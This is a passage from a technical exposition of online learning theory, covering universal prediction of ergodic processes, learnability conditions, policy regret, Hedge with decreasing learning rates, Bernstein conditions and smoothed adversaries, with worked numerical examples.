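Since ε can be as small as we like, Predictor's average loss converges to L*. The argument uses randomness only to evaluate the competitor. *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series* (2014) also derives convergence to L* from a worst-case regret bound, but with a different algorithm.

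Algoet, and later Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi, proved that some strategies reach L* on all bounded stationary ergodic processes. Biau and colleagues describe these strategies as either very complex or unreasonably slow to converge. Györfi and Lugosi later found a simpler strategy that combines many forecasters. Each forecaster divides the range of outcomes into cells, searches the history for stretches of k outcomes that fell into the same cells as the last k, and averages the outcomes that followed. Suppose the history is 0.3, −0.5, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1, 0.5, 0.4, −0.6, the two cells are the positive and the negative numbers, and k = 2. The last two outcomes are positive and then negative. This pattern occurred twice before, followed by 0.7 and 0.5, so the forecast is their average, 0.6. The strategy runs such a forecaster for every k and for finer and finer cells, and mixes their forecasts with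 exponential weights.

Biau and colleagues replace the cells with kernels or nearest neighbours and allow unbounded outcomes with a finite fourth moment. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2022) reduces this requirement to a finite second moment.

### Why no rate holds for all of these processes

Convergence to L* can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose a process repeats a string of M outcomes, each 1 or −1, forever, starting from a random position in the string. This process is stationary and ergodic, and L* = 0 because the infinite past determines the next outcome. But if we choose the string by tossing a fair coin M times, the first M outcomes are like fresh tosses to Predictor, and every strategy has an expected loss of at least 1 on each. So for every strategy and every N, some string of length N gives an expected average loss of at least 1 over the first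 N rounds, and no bound on the excess over L* that depends only on N can tend to zero.

A different constant for each process would not help either. We can add up infinitely many such periodic sequences, scaled by 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, with pairwise coprime periods. The sum is again stationary and ergodic, with L* = 0. Until the jth sequence has completed its first period, its contribution is unpredictable and keeps the average loss at least of order 9^(−j). We can make the periods grow as fast as we like, so for any strategy and any proposed rate, some choice of strings makes the average loss exceed every multiple of that rate infinitely often.

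A convergence rate requires some knowledge of how the outcomes depend on the past. In the example with coefficient 0.8, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster uses the last outcome as its signal, and its expected average loss is within 0.001 of L* after 10,000 rounds.

A low average loss also does not mean that the individual forecasts converge. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, prove a theorem by Bailey and Ryabko. For every strategy there is a stationary ergodic process of zeros and ones for which, with probability at least 1/8, the upper limit of the distance between the forecast and the true conditional expectation is at least 1/4.

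The proof uses a hidden counter that moves from 0 to 1 and then to 2. From 2 upwards, it climbs one step or falls back to 0 with equal probability. The outcome is 0 at heights 0 and 1, and 1 at every even height from 2 upwards. We choose the outcomes at odd heights from 3 upwards to defeat the given strategy. When the counter first reaches height 2k, the forecaster has never seen the outcome for height 2k + 1. The true expectation of the next outcome is 1/2 if that outcome is 1, and 0 if it is 0. If the forecast is more likely than not to be below 1/4, we choose 1, and otherwise we choose 0.

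These errors hardly affect the average loss, because great heights are rare. The counter is at height 20 about once in a million rounds.

### Which processes allow learning

Stationarity is convenient but not necessary. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks which random processes of signals allow learning. The outcome is f(x_n), where x_n is the signal and f is an unknown function. There is no noise, and the loss is bounded. A process is learnable if some method, possibly designed for that process, has average loss tending to 0 with probability one for every measurable f. Hanneke also looks for "optimistically universal" methods, which succeed on every learnable process.

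The answer depends on whether the learner continues to see outcomes. Hanneke found an exact condition for a rule that stays fixed after an initial sample. For every shrinking sequence of sets with no point common to all of them, the expected long-run frequency of signals in the sets must tend to 0 along the sequence. All stationary processes satisfy it.

On-line learning is possible for more processes than learning a fixed rule from a sample. Suppose the signal x_n is the whole part of √n, so that each whole number occurs for longer than the one before, and the outcome is f(x_n). A fixed rule fails because almost all later signals are numbers outside its sample. An on-line learner who remembers the outcome for each number makes an error only when a new number appears, which happens about 100 times in 10,000 rounds. If x_n = n, every signal is new and nobody can learn an arbitrary f.

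Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved that a process is learnable on-line if and only if, for every division of the signal space into countably many measurable cells, the number of cells visited in N rounds grows more slowly than N, with probability one. Hanneke had shown that this condition is necessary and had offered $1,000 for settling whether it is sufficient, and $5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal on-line method exists.

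Blanchard's method also resolves that question. It copies the outcome of the nearest earlier signal, but deletes each example after using it twice. Otherwise, a few misleading examples could keep causing errors.

Hanneke proved that the condition cannot be checked from data if there are infinitely many possible signals, because no consistent statistical test can then determine whether a process is learnable. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke, 2022) shows that, when the loss is unbounded, the only learnable processes are those that almost surely take finitely many values, and memorising the outcomes is enough to learn them.

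With noise, copying an earlier outcome no longer works. On fair coin tosses, copying has twice the expected squared loss of the best constant forecast. Blanchard and Jaillet therefore group related signals and mix constant forecasts within each group. For outcomes in a bounded interval, the method's average regret against every measurable rule has an upper limit of at most zero on exactly the same processes as in the noiseless case. This holds even if the outcomes react to earlier forecasts. Unlike Vovk's theorem, the result covers discontinuous rules, because it restricts the signals.

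Recent work restricts the rules as well. For rules with the values 0 and 1, Hanneke and Wang (2025) prove in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* that every process of signals is learnable exactly when the class has no infinite "VCL tree". In such a tree, Reality presents one signal, then two, then three and so on, with each group depending on the earlier answers, and the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones along the way. Threshold rules cannot produce all four patterns on two signals, so they have no such tree. With threshold rules, every process is therefore learnable by a method designed for it, but no single method succeeds on all processes. The first section's threshold game illustrates this, since Reality constructs a different sequence of signals against each strategy. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*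 (2026) extends the VCL-tree criterion to rules with more than two values, using a more complicated tree.

In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025), Reality can choose a new distribution for each signal, but only from a limited family. Two threshold rules disagree only on signals between their thresholds. If no distribution in the family has a density above 10, an interval with probability ε must have length at least ε/10, so Reality cannot keep narrowing the interval as it does in the threshold game. For linear classifiers in several dimensions, a family is learnable if and only if its projection onto every line is learnable for threshold rules. One algorithm succeeds on all learnable families without knowing which family Reality uses.

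### When outcomes react to forecasts

In Blanchard and Kpotufe's setting, outcomes may depend on Predictor's earlier forecasts. But they still compute regret by scoring each competing rule on the outcomes that occurred, not on those that the rule's own forecasts would have produced.

Suppose that each day a shop can keep its usual price or cut it, and a rival copies what the shop did the day before. The table shows the shop's loss.

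| Rival's price today | Shop keeps its price | Shop cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cut | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Whatever the rival charges, cutting its price reduces the shop's loss that day by 0.1. A shop that cuts every day for 1,000 days, starting when the rival charges the usual price, loses 799. It would have lost 899 by keeping the usual price against the rival's actual prices, so its regret is −100. But if the shop had kept its usual price from the start, the rival would have kept its price too, and the shop would have lost only 200.

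In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret to measure this difference. Let ℓ_n(a_1, …, a_n) be the loss on round n after the actions a_1, …, a_n. The policy regret against always choosing a is

Σ ℓ_n(a_1, …, a_n) − Σ ℓ_n(a, …, a),

whereas ordinary regret has ℓ_n(a_1, …, a_{n−1}, a) in the second sum. The shop's policy regret is 599. If the actions do not influence later losses, as when someone forecasts the weather, the two kinds of regret are equal.

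In the price example, no strategy can make both ordinary regret and policy regret small. Ordinary regret against always cutting grows by 0.1 each day the shop keeps its price, so an algorithm with low ordinary regret must cut the price on almost all days. Low policy regret requires keeping the price on almost all days.

Ordinary regret can also be too harsh if outcomes react to the current forecast. Let Y = 1, and suppose Reality chooses −1 after every positive forecast and 1 after every negative one. A Predictor who always forecasts 0.1 loses 1.21 per round and has an ordinary regret of 1.21 per round against the constant rule −1. But if Predictor had always forecast −1, every outcome would have been 1 and the loss would have been 4 per round.

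No strategy has low policy regret in every situation. Suppose Predictor chooses between two actions in round 1, one of which causes a loss of 1 in every later round while the other causes none. If Predictor doesn't know which is which, its expected policy regret is about N/2 in at least one of the two cases.

Predictor can keep policy regret low if the losses depend only on the last m actions, in a way that Reality fixes in advance. Predictor repeats each action for a block of B rounds. After the first m − 1 rounds of a block, the losses are the same as if Predictor had always used that action. Choosing each block's action by an ordinary low-regret method, using only the losses Predictor suffers, gives policy regret of order √(NB) + mN/B. For fixed m, taking B of order N^(1/3) reduces this bound to order N^(2/3). In the price example, with blocks of ten days, the shop would see losses of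 about 0.2 a day when it keeps its price and 0.8 when it cuts.

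## Algorithms that do better when the data turn out to be random

A regret bound that holds on every sequence also holds on random data, but it is no smaller there. Predictor rarely knows in advance how adversarial the outcomes will be, so an ideal algorithm would keep its worst-case bound and also have much lower regret whenever the data turned out to be random.

### When some rule has a small loss

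Vovk proved a second regret bound for Hilbert spaces, which depends on how well the competing rule itself does. Let L be the total loss of the rule D over N rounds, and let A = √(c² + 1)(‖D‖ + Y), where c is the embedding constant. Predictor has a strategy whose total regret is at most

2A √(L + A²) + 2A²

for every N and every D in the space. In this notation, the bound from the first section is 2YA√N.

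The strategy is the kernel strategy without the term that pulls each forecast towards zero. Let P be Predictor's own total loss. Without that term, the length of the accumulated error is at most √(c² + 1)√P instead of Y√(c² + 1)√N, and the rest of the regret proof gives

P ≤ L + 2A√P.

This is a quadratic inequality in √P. Its solution is √P ≤ A + √(L + A²), and squaring both sides gives the bound.

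The table shows the bound for a rule of norm 1 in H¹([0, 1]) with Y = 1, where A is about 3.04.

| Loss of D per round | Regret bound after 10,000 rounds | Regret bound after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 627 |
| 0.25 | 323 | 3,060 |
| 1 | 627 | 6,102 |
| Bound that ignores the loss of D | 608 | 6,083 |

If D fits every outcome exactly, the total regret never exceeds 37. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality once instead of twice, as in the section on Hilbert spaces, halves this bound to 18.5.

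Now suppose each outcome is D(x_n) plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. D then loses about 0.01 per round, so L grows in proportion to N and the bound is again of order √N, though the small noise makes it about ten times smaller in the long run. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, point out the same weakness in small-loss bounds for finite lists of rules. On typical random data even the best rule has a positive expected loss, so the bound is no better than the worst-case rate.

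### Losses with and without curvature

With squared loss and a finite list of K rules, Predictor needs no special algorithm for random data, because the aggregating algorithm's regret is at most 2Y² ln K on any data. No such bound holds for the absolute error |y − μ|, as the example of fair coin tosses shows.

Suppose the outcomes are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the list contains two rules, one that always forecasts 0 and one that always forecasts 1. Under squared loss, each rule loses about 1/2 per round, while a forecast of 1/2 loses only 1/4. More generally, when it is unclear which rule is better, a forecast between them beats both. Under absolute loss, forecasting between the rules gains nothing, because every forecast in [0, 1] has an expected loss of 1/2. The better rule in hindsight has an expected total loss about √(N/(2π)) below N/2, so every strategy has an expected regret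 of about 40 after 10,000 rounds. With K rules, the best possible worst-case regret for losses like absolute loss is of order √(N ln K).

Losses without curvature therefore leave more room for an algorithm to do better on random data, and much of the research concerns them. Until the discussion of bounded densities, the losses of a finite list of rules lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

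### Following the leader

Follow-the-leader, the simplest way to exploit a clear winner, copies the rule with the lowest total loss so far. The section on finite lists showed that an opponent who reacts to the forecasts can defeat it, but it can fail just as badly if Reality fixes the outcomes in advance. Take the constant forecasts 0 and 1 again, with absolute loss and the outcomes 0.25, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. After the first round, rule 0 leads by 0.5, but the next outcome is 1. Rule 1 then leads by 0.5, but the next outcome is 0, and this pattern repeats. Follow-the-leader therefore loses 1 in every round after the first, while each rule loses about 1/2 per round on average, so the regret after 1,000 rounds is about 500. Squared loss would not help, because the lead would switch in the same rounds.

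Follow-the-leader does very well on independent draws. Suppose each outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Always predicting 1 has an expected loss of 0.4 per round, and always predicting 0 has an expected loss of 0.6. Follow-the-leader chooses the worse rule whenever zeros have outnumbered ones so far, and half of the time when the counts are tied. This happens in 12.5 rounds on average over an infinitely long game. Each wrong choice adds 0.2 to the expected loss, so the expected regret against the better rule is at most 2.5, however long the game lasts. If the expected losses of the two rules differ by Δ instead of 0.2, the bound is 1/(2Δ).

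In this section, regret is measured against the rule with the smallest expected loss, as in the section on independent draws, not against the best rule in hindsight.

### Hedge with a decreasing learning rate

Hedge works with any bounded losses. It weights the rules as the aggregating algorithm does, but its learning rate η_n can change from round to round. Predictor's loss is the weighted average of the rules' losses. With η_n = 2√((ln K)/n), the regret is at most √(N ln K) on any data.

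This cautious tuning turns out to work on random data as well. Mourtada and Gaïffas assume that the losses in different rounds are independent draws from one distribution, and that the best rule's expected loss is lower than every other rule's by at least Δ. For three or more rules, they prove that the expected regret against the best rule is at most

(4 ln K + 25)/Δ

for every N. Hedge does not have to know Δ, or even that the data are random.

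The proof divides the game into two phases. During roughly the first 8(ln K)/Δ² rounds, noise can make another rule look best, and the worst-case bound limits the regret to order (ln K)/Δ. After n rounds in the second phase, the best rule's lead over each other rule is very likely to be at least Δn/2. The other rules' weights then shrink roughly as exp(−Δ√(n ln K)), which is fast enough that the regret added in this phase has a finite sum.

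For ten rules and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 342. The worst-case bound is smaller for about the first 51,000 rounds and larger after that. Mourtada and Gaïffas also construct distributions on which every algorithm has a regret of at least (ln K)/(256Δ), so no algorithm can improve on the order (ln K)/Δ.

The decreasing learning rate is essential for Hedge to adapt. If Predictor knows N, a constant rate proportional to √((ln K)/N) gives a worst-case bound of the same order, but Hedge does not adapt with that rate. Suppose one rule never loses and nine others lose 1 in every round. For N = 10,000, the usual constant rate √(8(ln K)/N) is about 0.043, so Hedge takes dozens of rounds to shift its weight to the rule that never loses, and its total regret is about 54. With the decreasing rate, which starts at about 3, the regret is 1.8. Restarting Hedge at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a new constant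 rate each time, does not make it adapt either.

This improvement does not require the data to be independent, or even random. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a bound of nearly the same form that holds if, from some round on, the best rule leads every other rule by at least Δn. An opponent may choose the losses in any way that meets this condition.

### Rules that are almost as good as the best

A small gap does not always make a problem hard. Suppose the second of two rules has the same loss as the first except in a random 1 per cent of rounds, when it loses 1 more, so the gap is 0.01. Follow-the-leader can make only one mistake, in the first round where the rules differ, so its expected regret is at most 1/2. Hedge with the decreasing rate reacts slowly to such a small lead, and its regret is about 60.

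This problem is easy because the difference between the two losses hardly fluctuates. The Bernstein condition measures this property. Let Z be the loss of some rule minus the loss of the best rule in the same round. The condition requires that, for some constants B and κ with κ between 0 and 1,

E(Z² | past) ≤ B · E(Z | past)^κ

in every round and for every rule. In the example both expectations are 0.01, so the condition holds with κ = 1 and B = 1. A gap of Δ always implies κ = 1 with B = 1/Δ. For losses between 0 and 1, κ = 0 imposes no restriction.

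Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2016), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, show that some existing algorithms exploit this condition automatically. One of them, Squint, has a regret of at most

√(VC) + C

against any given rule on any data. Here V is the sum of the squared differences between Predictor's loss and the rule's loss, and C is of order ln K + ln ln N. Since V is at most N, the worst-case regret is of order √(NC).

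If the condition holds with κ = 1, the expected value of V is at most B times the expected regret r against the best rule. Then r ≤ √(BCr) + C, which implies r ≤ (B + 2)C, so the expected regret stays bounded apart from the very slowly growing ln ln N. For other values of κ, the same reasoning gives expected regret of order N^((1−κ)/(2−κ)), up to powers of C. This is N^(1/3) for κ = 1/2 and √N for κ = 0. The algorithm does not use B or κ.

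The condition also covers some dependent data. Suppose Predictor forecasts a sequence of bits using all 256 rules that map the last three bits to a forecast of the next one, and loses 1 for each error. The worst-case regret is of order √(8N). Now let the sequence be a Markov chain in which the last three bits determine the probability that the next bit is 1, and let this probability always be at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The condition then holds with κ = 1 and B = 5. Koolen and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is restrictive for dependent data, because the same rule must be best in expectation in every round.

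For squared loss on well-specified data, κ = 1 holds without any gap. If D differs from the true expectation by d, its expected extra loss is d², and the two losses never differ by more than 4Yd. The condition therefore holds with B = 16Y² for every rule, however close it is to the best. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) develops this connection into a general theory, showing that, under weak assumptions, conditions on the noise and on the curvature of the loss are versions of a single requirement.

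### Between independent and adversarial data

Real data may be neither independent draws nor the moves of an opponent. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, let Reality choose a new distribution in every round, but only from a fixed convex set, which Predictor does not know. They call a rule effective if some distribution in the set makes it the best in expectation. Let K₀ be the number of effective rules, and let every other rule have an expected loss at least Δ₀ above that of the best effective rule in each round. The best possible regret is then of order

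√(N ln K₀) + (ln K)/Δ₀.

If the set contains a single distribution with one best rule, K₀ = 1 and the first term vanishes. If the set contains every distribution, K₀ = K and the bound has the worst-case rate. Suppose only two of a million weather models are ever the best, one in wet periods and the other in dry ones. The first term is then 4.5 times smaller than the worst-case regret.

Hedge with the standard decreasing learning rate is optimal at both extremes but not between them. With only two effective rules, its regret can still be of order √(N ln K). Bilodeau and colleagues therefore make the learning rate depend on the entropy of the current weights, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is close to ln K₀ when K₀ rules share nearly all the weight equally. Their final algorithm, Meta-CARE, combines this method with standard Hedge and attains the best possible regret rate without knowing K₀ or Δ₀.

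Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, study a "stochastically extended adversary", which chooses a distribution for each round without any restriction. Predictor chooses a point in a convex set of diameter W, such as the coefficients of a linear rule, and the loss is a convex function of that point. Two quantities describe the data. The first, σ̄², is the average variance of the gradient of the loss. The second, Σ̄², is the average squared change in the expected gradient from one round to the next. If the expected loss has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most β, the regret is of order

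W(σ̄ + Σ̄)√N + βW².

For example, suppose Predictor forecasts a single number in [−1, 1] under squared loss, so that W = 2. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their mean jumps once, by 1, in 10,000 rounds, then σ̄ = 0.2, Σ̄ = 0.02, and the main term is 44. If the outcomes instead alternate between −1 and 1 with no randomness, then σ̄ = 0, Σ̄ is about 4, and the main term is 800.

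The algorithm predicts that the next gradient will resemble the last one, and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. On independent draws Σ̄ = 0, but the regret is still of order σ̄√N, so noise affects this bound much as it affects Vovk's small-loss bound. For strongly convex losses, which include squared loss in this example, log N replaces √N. The result also covers independent data that an opponent has partly corrupted. If the corruption changes the expected gradients by at most C in total, it adds only order √C to the regret. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) extends the analysis to a variant of mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent.

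### Signals with a bounded density

Another intermediate setting restricts only the signals and leaves the outcomes to an opponent. It comes from smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though some rare inputs make it extremely slow. A smoothed adversary sees everything so far and then chooses the distribution from which the next signal is drawn. The density of that distribution relative to a fixed base distribution must not exceed a number ρ. If ρ = 1, the signals are independent draws from the base distribution. As ρ grows, the adversary approaches the unrestricted Reality.

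As in Blanchard and Kpotufe's setting, the threshold counterexample no longer works when the density is bounded, and a grid of thresholds illustrates how small the regret becomes. Let the base distribution be uniform on [0, 1], with ρ = 10, N = 10,000 and Y = 1. Predictor divides the interval into 100,000 equal cells and mixes the 100,001 threshold rules that jump at the cell endpoints.

1. In each round, any given cell receives the signal with probability at most 10/100,000, or 1/N, whatever has happened before.
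2. The probability that a given cell receives k or more signals is therefore at most 1/k!. With probability above 99 per cent, no cell receives more than ten.
3. Every threshold rule agrees with one of the mixed rules outside a single cell. Their forecasts differ in at most ten rounds, and their losses by at most 4 in each.

Predictor's total regret against every threshold rule is therefore at most 2 ln 100,001 + 40, or about 63. In the original game it was at least 10,000.

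*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) proves that, for a class of rules with values 0 and 1 and a loss that counts errors, the best possible regret is of order √(Nd ln ρ), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of signals on which its rules produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. For threshold rules, d is 1.

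The adversary can make signals in different rounds depend on one another. Haghtalab and colleagues overcome this difficulty by showing that all the signals very probably lie within a larger sample of independent draws from the base distribution. To construct such a sample by rejection when ρ = 10, one takes 160 independent draws in each round and accepts each with a probability proportional to the adversary's density at that point. The first accepted draw has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. The probability that some round in 10,000 has no accepted draw is below 0.001. Any region that contains few of the independent draws therefore also contains few of the adversary's signals.

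*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to numerical rules, including nonparametric classes, with regret within logarithmic factors of the rate for independent draws. For example, no strategy can compete with the nondecreasing functions from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] in the unrestricted game, because they include threshold rules, but against a smoothed adversary the regret is of order √N up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes only that the loss is convex and changes at a bounded rate, so it does not use the curvature of squared loss.

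These guarantees come from non-constructive proofs or from algorithms that are too slow to run. Block and colleagues also study faster algorithms, which call a routine that finds the best rule for a given set of examples, but the regret bounds of these algorithms grow as a power of ρ instead of its logarithm. They prove that algorithms that must choose a rule from the class before seeing the signal need computing time of at least order √ρ. For generalised linear rules, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) gives efficient algorithms with nearly optimal regret.

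Smoothed data can be harder to learn from than independent draws. In *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024) construct a class with an unlimited number of labels that is learnable from independent draws but not against a smoothed adversary.

### When the base distribution is unknown

The grid of thresholds works because Predictor knows that the base distribution is uniform. If nearly all of the base distribution lay in one tiny, unknown interval, the grid would be too coarse there. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states that essentially the same results hold without this knowledge, but later work shows that the dependence on ρ is then much worse.

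Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study squared loss with an unknown base distribution and arbitrary bounded outcomes. They measure a class by its pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to numerical rules by classifying each forecast as above or below a cut-off chosen for that signal. For a class of pseudo-dimension d, their algorithm has expected regret of order √(ρdN), up to logarithms. For linear rules with two or more coefficients, they prove a lower bound of order √((ρ − 1)dN) when this is below N. When Predictor knows the base distribution, the bound depends on ρ only through its logarithm. So for ρ = 100, not knowing the distribution makes the regret bound about ten times larger, up to logarithms.

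The lower bound does not contradict the logarithmic regret of the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, because that guarantee grows with the squared size of the coefficients. It is therefore useless against rules with arbitrarily large coefficients.

Chen and Yu's algorithm, Hedge-Cover, mixes the forecasts of many experts. Each expert forecasts with a rule consistent with all of its own earlier forecasts, except at certain prescribed rounds, when it announces a prescribed value. Experts with fewer exceptions have larger initial weights. Because the signals have a bounded density, some expert can follow any given rule in the class with few exceptions. For 100 rounds there are about 10²³⁰ experts, so the result shows what regret is achievable but doesn't give a practical algorithm. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose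 regret has the best possible dependence on N and ρ but is larger by a factor of √d.

Random outcomes do not always help in this setting. For some classes of VC dimension d, the regret is of order √((ρ − 1)dN) even if a rule in the class fits every outcome exactly. Chen and Yu show that when the noise has a standard deviation above 1, the regret grows in proportion to it. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) studies probability forecasts under logarithmic loss. Its bounds depend on an entropy that compares the forecast distributions only on a sample of signals.

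Richer nonparametric classes remain an open problem when the base distribution is unknown and the learner is compared with the best rule in hindsight. Chen and Yu's theorem requires a finite pseudo-dimension, so it doesn't cover even the class of nondecreasing functions.

### From finite lists to function classes

The bounds of order (ln K)/Δ do not apply to the function classes in the earlier sections, because those classes contain functions arbitrarily close to the best one, which leaves no gap. The Bernstein condition is more useful because it allows near-copies of the best rule. Koolen and colleagues extend Squint to infinite classes by spreading its initial weights over ε-nets. If the metric entropy grows only as log(1/ε), the regret has the same rate as for a finite list, up to a factor of log N. If the entropy grows as (1/ε)^γ, they expect their bounds to be suboptimal, because exponential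 weights cannot exploit chaining.

For squared loss, Vovk's mixture of nets of widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on already adapts to random data. The best net for well-specified data is much coarser than the best net against an opponent (see the section on independent draws). The mixture contains all the widths, so Predictor does not need to know which kind of data to expect.

For one-dimensional signals, adapting to randomness can improve on the best worst-case exponent only when the smoothness s is below 1/2. In that case, Predictor can use the aggregating algorithm to combine the chaining forecaster and the mixture of nets. The combined loss is at most 2Y² ln 2 more than the smaller of their two losses. With s = 1/4, the combined strategy has regret of order N^0.75 on any data, and of order N^0.67 against the true expectation on well-specified data. Neither component is practical to compute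 for general classes.

The faster rate holds only for regret against the true expectation. Fair coin tosses are well-specified data, but they still force an expected regret of order N^0.75 against the best rule in hindsight.
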